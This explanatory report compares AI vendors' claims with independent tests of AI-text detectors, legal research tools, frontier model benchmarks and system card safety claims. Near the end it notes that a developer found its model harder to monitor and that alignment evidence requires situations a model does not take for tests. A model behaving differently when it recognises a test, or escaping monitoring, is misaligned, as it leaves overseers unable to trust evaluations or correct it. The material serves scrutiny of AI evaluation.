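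In *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, Adam and Cui call the company's detector "the most accurate solution available". They offer the raw predictions to researchers who want to reproduce the results, which is more than many vendors do. GPTZero announced that it had beaten Pangram on the "Chicago Booth Benchmark" in 2026, with about 99% accuracy. This was GPTZero's own announcement, although the benchmark's name could suggest that the university ran the comparison. The accuracy is plausible, since GPTZero had reached 99.0% at a fixed threshold in the original study. The claim to have beaten Pangram is weaker, because either company could have adjusted its detector after seeing the published study.

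None of these tests included Turnitin. The company claims a false positive rate below 1% for documents in which its software marks more than 20% of the text as AI-written. It checked this on 800,000 pieces of writing from before ChatGPT, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). The sample was far larger than any outside tester's, but Turnitin ran the test itself. Turnitin declined to let Bloomberg's reporters test its service when they were investigating false accusations for *Do AI Detectors Work?*.

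Turnitin has also given a false positive rate of about 4% for individual sentences. Its product chief, Annie Chechitelli, explained in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* that this is separate from the document rate. At 4%, a human essay of 50 sentences would have two wrongly highlighted sentences on average. The essay would still count as correctly judged, because two sentences are well below the 20% mark, but a teacher who sees the highlighting may suspect the student.

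As with a police watchlist, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the target is. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* to its staff cites a calculation by Bassett and colleagues for a detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Fewer than half of its flags are correct if 1% of the papers are AI-written, compared with about 96% if 20% are. A university seldom knows what share of its papers are AI-written. Washington State University, which already barred staff from using a detector's result as the only evidence against a student, had cancelled Turnitin's AI detection by February 2026.

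## Legal research tools sold as free of invented citations

Language models sometimes present false statements as fact, an error called hallucination. They have invented court cases, which lawyers then cited in briefs. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that had recorded hallucinations in 2,203 court matters, more than half of them from 2026.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated American legal research. In 2023 both began selling AI tools that answer questions from their own legal databases, and promoted them as more trustworthy than general chatbots. The first systematic independent test found that the tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of its questions. Whether that contradicts the advertising depends partly on how hallucination is defined.

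### What the companies promised

LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in the United States in October 2023, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". For everything else the tool produced, LexisNexis claimed only in the same press release that it "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations". The trade press did not always preserve this distinction. The full headline of LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) referred to "hallucination-free answers". In 2024 LexisNexis strengthened its claim to "100% hallucination-free" linked citations.

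Thomson Reuters launched AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw the following month. In the company's article *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, senior director Erik Lindberg described hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false" and said, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". The same article told lawyers to read the cited documents before relying on an answer. In February 2024 another executive said the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, had advertised that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

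Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then passes them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. A model that has the text of real cases is less likely to invent one, but the search can still return the wrong case, and the model can misread the cases it receives.

### The Stanford test

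In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly from Stanford University, put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and the more limited Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4, a general model, without access to a legal database.

Eighty questions were on general points of law, some taken from practice bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that varied between courts or had changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they could not select the ones the tools got wrong.

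Graders scored the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave correct information without a source. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, scored 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grade on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
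|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so the vendors were right that their tools were an improvement. But Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it left questions unanswered. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its answers, Westlaw's tool in 44% and Practical Law AI in nearly half.

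Westlaw's answers were also the longest, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If the risk of an error rises with every word, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated on about 26% of the questions with answers as long as Westlaw's. On that rough assumption, length explains about half of the difference between their hallucination rates.

The tools also tended to fail in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found useful documents and then misdescribed them.

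These rates do not show how often a lawyer would encounter a hallucination in ordinary work, because the researchers chose difficult questions and only the vendors know what their customers usually ask. The researchers designed the test to find out whether RAG had solved the problem, and RAG clearly had not. Hallucinations were common even on general legal questions, including those from bar exams.

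### Real cases that do not support the answer

A lawyer can catch an invented source fairly easily by looking it up. It is harder to notice that a real source does not support the statement it is cited for, because the link works and the lawyer has to read the case.

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, that another judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that the case existed. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* as establishing a rule, when the US Supreme Court had held the opposite. It also described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

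Automatic citation checks do not necessarily catch such errors. LexisNexis uses its Shepard's service to check whether cited cases are still good law. In a trial question before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave a standard for abortion cases that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a later case that described the old standard, and Shepard's correctly marked that case as sound.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, omitting those cases made the citations look better but hid the source of the statements most likely to be false.

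### The defence that the citations exist

After the tests on the first version of its tool, LexisNexis released a second and explained that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". On this reading, the company had promised only that a link would lead to a real document. This reading has some support in the launch release, where the company treated hallucinations as "invented content" and claimed only to minimise them.

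The published rates combine false statements with misused sources, so readers cannot recalculate them for each company's definition. The 20 hallucinations that the researchers printed give some idea of the split. All 20 misstate the law or what a court did. None names a case that doesn't exist, though one contains an invented paragraph in a real set of court rules. The researchers chose the examples, so the full set may differ. If it is similar, a definition that includes false statements about the law would count nearly all the hallucinations, while one limited to invented sources would exclude nearly all of them.

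The gap between LexisNexis's literal promise and the test results comes mostly from differing definitions. The study does not show that LexisNexis's links led to invented cases, although it mentions a user's report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025 in 2024. For Thomson Reuters, the gap comes mostly from errors in the answers, because Lindberg's definition covered any plausible but false response. He had also said that the company's checks "ensure our answers are grounded in good law", which was untrue of many answers in the test.

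By the end of 2023, Thomson Reuters had given customers two definitions of hallucination. At the launch, Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, distinguished hallucination from accuracy and called accuracy the bigger problem, according to LawSites' *Major Thomson Reuters News* (2023). This was a fair warning about the errors the researchers later found.

LexisNexis's narrow promise had some value, since citing an invented case can lead to sanctions. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" could reasonably expect the cited case to support the answer, as the LawSites headline suggests. Under the standard Commissioner Ferguson applied to IntelliVision, LexisNexis would need evidence that its cited cases support its answers, as well as evidence that its links work. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that researchers apply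 a stricter test by checking whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date.

### The dispute over access

The first version of the Stanford study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters sold the tool to law firms but refused the researchers' three requests for access, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. When they published their results in May 2024, some in the industry questioned the findings.

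Practical Law AI was a poor substitute because it searches articles by Thomson Reuters' in-house lawyers rather than searching cases and statutes directly, which explains why it left so many questions unanswered. The researchers acknowledged that it was "a more limited product". LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, said the refusals illustrated the lack of transparency in the field.

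Thomson Reuters then gave the team access to AI-Assisted Research, its Westlaw tool. The team put the same questions to it between 23 and 27 May and published a revised study in June. The tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Practical Law AI, but also about twice as many hallucinated ones. The choice of product did matter, as critics had said, but testing the more capable one made Thomson Reuters' claim about hallucinations look worse. The peer-reviewed version, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), uses the same tests from spring 2024.

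Vendors can make testing difficult even after they grant access. LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access, and the researchers had to paste each question into the vendors' websites by hand, which is one reason they asked only 202. A vendor also receives every question a tester submits, so it could correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Large law firms can run their own trials but don't necessarily publish the results. Paul Weiss, for example, evaluated a competing product, Harvey, and released no results.

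### Vals AI's tests

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, avoids the access problem by asking vendors to take part. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered tasks such as summarising documents and included Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research, which Vals AI postponed to a separate study, according to Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms*.

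LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both declined to take part in that study, which appeared in October 2025, and neither explained why, according to LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A third large vendor, vLex, took part but withdrew before publication, saying that the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Vals AI's terms allow such withdrawals, so the published scores come only from companies that agreed to their release.

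Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares ChatGPT, three smaller legal products and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing who or what had produced it.

| Participant | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
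| Lawyers | 71% |

Legal products did better than ChatGPT at citing suitable authorities (76% to 70% on average) but were no more accurate. This gives some support to the vendors' argument that a legal database improves a tool's sources, but is weaker evidence that it improves the answers.

These scores are not directly comparable with the Stanford figures. Vals AI awarded up to three points for accuracy, so 80% is an average mark, not the share of answers that were right. Vals AI would give two points to an answer that reached the correct conclusion with a minor factual error, but the Stanford graders would have counted that answer as hallucinated.

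The lawyers scored lower partly because they tended to write shorter answers, which lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answer. However, they received fewer zeros than the AI products. Vals AI disclosed that at least one participant was its customer.

A later Vals AI test, reported in November 2026, compared 23 AI models on helping people with civil legal problems, but it does not provide results for the missing vendors. The models met 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*.

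### Newer products and newer figures

The 17% and 33% rates are for products that the vendors have since replaced. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — August 2026 Releases* (2026) describes the latest CoCounsel as "a complete rebuild". Independent tests appear much more slowly than new versions, and each covers only particular tools and tasks, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026).

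*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) has the newest independent figures for both vendors, but they cover only one narrow task. Both companies advertise tools that compare the law of all 50 states. Westlaw promises "comprehensive reports", and LexisNexis says its tool does in minutes what used to take weeks. The researchers, also at Stanford, asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states had certain provisions in their unemployment insurance law. They took the correct answers from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

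| Tool | Questions answered correctly | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing provisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Neither commercial tool scored far above the 50% that the study gives for answering "yes" every time. Westlaw AI found most of the provisions but also reported hundreds that the official survey did not list. Lexis+ AI made far fewer false reports but missed about seven in ten provisions. A lawyer could check Westlaw AI's list and remove the errors, but checking Lexis+ AI's list would not reveal the provisions it missed.

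The comparison favours STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped to develop. They found that many of its apparent errors were omissions in the official survey, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so some of Westlaw's apparent false reports may have been correct. Westlaw also limits queries to 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. That limit is part of the product, but the shortening may have made the questions harder to interpret.

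Court records show that the newer tools can still contribute to errors, but not how often they do. In *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after the August 2025 release, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). In October 2026, another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, as *Commit or Abstain?* reports. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that answers from both vendors' AI sound reasonable but often cite cases that "do not stand for the principles" attributed to them.

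## Frontier models' benchmark scores and what others measured

Developers of frontier models advertise them largely through benchmarks, which are usually fixed sets of problems that a program can grade. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can run many of the same tests, so these claims are easier to check than those of the legal publishers. But a score also depends on how much computation the tester allows for each problem and on the harness (or scaffold), the software that lets the model use tools such as web search. Epoch AI notes in *Why benchmarking is hard* that testers face choices like these at every stage, which makes any two scores hard to compare.

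### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a model called o3 and said it could solve just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems assembled by Epoch AI. The next-best model solved about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

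Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had qualified the company's figure by saying o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". This meant the model did a great deal of computation on each problem. Customers could not buy that configuration in April. The two tests differed in at least three ways.

| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and harness | "Aggressive" settings, OpenAI's own harness | Epoch AI's settings and harness |
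| Version of o3 | December 2024 preview | April 2025 release |
| Problems | Probably an early set of 180 | A later set of 290 |

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's test. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI lists a stronger harness, more computing and the different problems as possible causes of the gap, but does not say how much each contributed.

The change of problems can explain only part of the 15-percentage-point gap. The released o3's 10% is 29 of 290 problems, and OpenAI's 25% is 45 of 180. If the later set included the earlier one and all 29 solved problems came from it, the released o3 would have scored 16% on OpenAI's set, which leaves nine points unexplained. Luck is also unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times its standard error.

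The change of version probably affected the scores. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for cost and everyday usefulness, so its results might differ from those in the demonstration, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs separate reasoning tests, also found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

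The effects of computing power and the test harness are harder to separate from the effect of the model version. To do so, a tester would have to run the December model at ordinary settings or the April model at aggressive ones. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, a smaller model, while Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. A similar gap for a second model suggests that OpenAI's way of running the test accounts for a good part of the difference.

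FrontierMath was also less independent of OpenAI than it had appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded its development, which was not publicly known when OpenAI demonstrated o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set. Epoch AI conceded that it had not explained this clearly enough. Access to the solutions does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on them. The main purpose of the holdout set is to help detect such training, since a much lower score on it than on the other problems would be a warning sign.

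### Llama 4's place on a chat leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. A user types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site's operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), converts the votes into a score similar to a chess rating. On such a scale, a model that leads another by 100 points would be expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

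Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted by the software developer Willison, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. LMArena ranked that version 32nd, below several older models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

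The experimental variant seems to have pleased voters partly through long, neatly formatted answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the variant fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted its scores for length and formatting. Fifth is still far above 32nd, so presentation was probably not its only advantage.

Meta's claim was literally true because the announcement contained the word "experimental", but a reader would naturally have taken the ranking as evidence about the model on offer. LMArena promised to change its policies "so this confusion doesn't occur in the future" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

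### Private tests of many variants

Meta's experimental variant was one of many it tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of about two million Chatbot Arena votes and 243 models. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had tested ten. A company could publish only the score of its best variant.

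The researchers tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers disclose that most of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and built the models in these experiments.

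"The Leaderboard Illusion" also argues that private testing gives companies valuable data, because they can collect the requests users send to their models. The paper estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In a separate experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena rejected most of this. Arena's *Our response* says that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that large companies submit more models because they build more. LMArena had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to 500 fixed questions, so the training experiment does not measure gains on the live leaderboard. That objection is sound, although users' requests could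 still help a company learn what voters like.

One dispute is mostly about what counts as an open model. LMArena said the paper understated open models' share of the leaderboard, giving it as 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose developers disclose less. Together these come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

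LMArena also correctly pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. This does not answer the criticism, because a company with two noisy scores for the same model could still publish the higher one. LMArena's first reply had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison similarly thought this reply ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep the lower scores secret.

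LMArena announced plans to change its rules in response. If a company tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company submits N variants that are all equally good, each with a true score of 1200. Because each receives a limited number of votes, its measured score differs from 1200 by a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best variant is

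expected best score = 1200 + c(N) × σ

where c(N) is the average size of the largest of N random errors, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for one variant, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Variants tested | Expected best score, σ = 10 | Expected best score, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 | 1203 |
| 10 | 1215 | 1208 |
| 27 | 1220 | 1210 |
| 50 | 1222 | 1211 |

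Singh and colleagues' margins of error imply an error of roughly 10 points. An error of 5 points gives the same result as LMArena's own simulation, in which 50 tests with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points. An 11-point lead means fewer than two extra wins in every 100 votes, but it can move a company up several places where models' scores are close.

This inflation shrinks after release, because chance is as likely to make new votes lower the score as raise it. If half the votes behind a score were cast after release, only half the inflation remains. LMArena's planned provisional label would therefore address the problem if readers noticed it.

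Variants can also differ in quality, in which case picking the best one produces a real gain. In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena criticises Singh and colleagues for combining this effect with luck in their simulation. Singh and colleagues report two inconsistent results from that simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from twenty. By the formula above, the spread between variants would have to be 65 points for the first result and 27 for the second. As LMArena objected, the result depends almost entirely on the spread the researchers assume.

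A real gain in score helps customers only if the company sells them the variant that achieved it. A lucky gain of 10 or 20 points probably doesn't explain Maverick's fall of 30 places. More likely, Meta entered a different model from the one it released.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary benchmarks. A model that solves half of the problems on average will score 50% on a 100-problem test, give or take 5 points. The best of ten runs will typically score nearly 58%. A developer who publishes that run has reported a real result, but customers should expect the model to solve about half of such problems.

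### GPT-6 Astra's launch scores

By 2026 the leading models had near-perfect scores on some benchmarks, but their scores still depended on the test conditions. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Forlini found that several figures on the launch page changed within hours. The table shows some of these figures.

| Measure and model | First version | About three hours later | Next day |
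|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

The changes in the mathematics scores look larger as percentages than as numbers of problems solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 43 problems, two of them public. Each of the 41 private problems is worth 2.4 percentage points, and all the published scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 36 problems solved to 32 and then 34, while Astra stayed at 40.

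OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version, harness and run, and that it had corrected the page to give its best estimates. Two Anthropic models gained on a health benchmark, so not every change favoured Astra. The hallucination rate is harder to judge because the test is OpenAI's own. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that Astra's system card does not even give the number of questions in the test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late revisions but wanted companies to explain what had changed.

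OpenAI claimed that Astra scored 99.99% on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which is one of the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning tests. The foundation measured 99.9% when it gave Astra a particularly powerful harness, but 63% with the benchmark's standard harness. Even the lower score beat every other model then on public release, but a customer without a comparably powerful harness should not expect the advertised result.

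OpenAI's launch page states that its scores are the highest achieved at any level of effort. For one test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the time as well as the score. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A customer can use these figures to weigh an improvement in score against the time each task takes, which is difficult with only a maximum score.

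A broader outside comparison shows a smaller lead over rivals. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs many benchmarks under its own conditions, gave Astra 53 points on its general index, level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra and Fable 5.1 also tied on its coding index. The firm had earlier found that Astra performed similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

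### How often developers and outsiders agree

Independent tests largely support developers' scores on some benchmarks. Epoch AI compared self-reported scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using the best available model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
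| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the developers' scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, and the developers' scores were only 0.7 points higher on average. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. Even Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick was within 3 points of Epoch AI's, so the company's misleading chat ranking did not mean that all its figures were unreliable. The comparison could have missed small exaggerations, since a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant. It also covers only one benchmark and models from 2023 to 2025,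 which their developers have since replaced.

Vendors' GPQA scores have not always matched independent results. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often do not report their prompts and other settings.

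Larger comparisons show more disagreement. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study from the AI safety fellowship programme SPAR, compared 194 scores reported by developers with outside results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

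The average gap of 5.0 points may give the wrong idea of an ordinary case. SPAR's *How We Built This* presents a gap of 0.2 points, for the Chinese model MiMo-V2-Flash, as typical. Both figures can be right only if a minority of large gaps accounts for most of the average, and the published distribution is skewed that way. The study also used language models to match the names of models and benchmarks, and its own audit found a bias in which variants it selected. Some of the gaps may therefore come from comparing different versions of a model.

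Anka Reuel, one of the critics of Astra's launch figures, also led a much larger survey of published scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a score from only one party, so most scores could not be compared. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups (52%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

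These findings are compatible. GPQA Diamond is a question-and-answer test that needs no tools, so careful testers have relatively few ways to run it differently. Agent benchmarks involve a harness, time limits and a simulated computer, any of which can fail. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could have scored anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set. Reuel and colleagues found that reports from developers alone were more common for agent benchmarks than for safety benchmarks, so independent testers often do not repeat the tests where a second run is most needed.

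### What developers disclose about their tests

Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had published results. The developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the tests, such as the limit on answer length, and the outside parties supplied 16.6% of them.

Developers also choose how to report rival models' scores. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Developers took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports in 22 of them and reran the competing models under a single setup in only eight. The copied scores may come from tests with different settings. If a company's own test conditions add 5 points to its model's score, the model can appear to beat an equally good rival that was tested under less favorable conditions.

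Eight of the 40 reports included an evaluation by a third party. One was the 2023 report on Mistral 7B, whose developer also reran every competing model itself. Türkoğlu used language models to classify the reports and a script to check their quotations. No person has yet checked the classifications, though the two main models agreed well on these items. The sample is weak evidence about current practice at the largest companies because it covers only open-weight models and goes back to 2020, with only two reports from 2026.

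Epoch AI's index of overall ability combines its own tests with other organisations' leaderboards and, for 14 mostly older benchmarks, scores it takes from developers. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* (2026) argues that independent reruns of benchmarks exist but people do not usually cite their results. It proposes that outside auditors run every benchmark in a model's release announcement, as they already do for some safety evaluations.

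### When the answer key is wrong

Independent testers can also mark correct answers as wrong, and this matters more as models improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked physicists for unpublished research calculations that would take a leading specialist about a day or less, and collected 50. Astra gave the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. One of the project's coordinators works for Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, so the team had no obvious commercial reason to favor Astra.

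After the final runs, the team found that two of the problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer could be correct. It accepted the different conventions the AI systems had chosen and warned that it might have missed other ambiguities. Each problem is worth 2 percentage points, so marking three correct answers wrong for this reason would have lowered Astra's score from 98% to 92%.

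In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Models' scores rose, but their rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. OpenAI's 25% score for o3 and Epoch AI's 10% both predate these corrections.

A developer and an outside tester who use the same faulty answer key will make the same scoring errors, so their agreement shows only that they ran the test in similar ways. If the key is wrong for 5% of a benchmark's problems, a model that answers every problem correctly will score 95% in both tests. A model that gets 5% of the problems wrong on a benchmark with a perfect key will receive the same score.

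Testers tend to look for errors in the answer key among the answers they have marked wrong, especially when a strong model gives them. Checking only those answers can raise a score but never lower it. If the key contains the same mistake as the model's answer, the answer counts as correct and nobody has a reason to recheck it. Rechecking a random sample of the answers marked right would help find these cases.

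## Frontier developers' safety reports and what outside testers found

Developers of frontier models also publish safety results, usually in a system card, a report released with a model that describes its abilities, risks and safeguards. A careless test usually lowers a model's score. That hurts a developer who wants a high score on a mathematics benchmark, but it makes the model look safer on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, where the developer usually hopes for a low score.

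OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains more than 70 charts and the findings of several outside organisations. According to the AI news publication Transformer, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" at launch. An aligned model acts as its developers and users intend. Transformer found the card much less reassuring than this claim, partly because OpenAI acknowledged in it that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models.

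### What a system card claims

Most safety claims in a system card fall into three groups. A developer may claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards stop people from misusing it, or that it behaves as intended when nobody is trying to misuse it.

| Claim | Example from the Astra card | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Astra is below OpenAI's Critical level in biology | Testers tried hard to bring the ability out, and a model that had it would have passed the test |
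| The safeguards work | Four private testing organisations found no serious way past them | Skilled attackers had enough time and access |
| The model behaves as intended | Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Good behaviour in varied situations that the model did not train on and does not take for tests |

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities by level. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat, and a Critical one could help an expert develop a new threat. OpenAI treated Astra as High because it exceeded the indicative threshold on three of four tests. It fell short on all four of the other tests, which were meant to detect Critical ability. In one, it had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function, and it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60.

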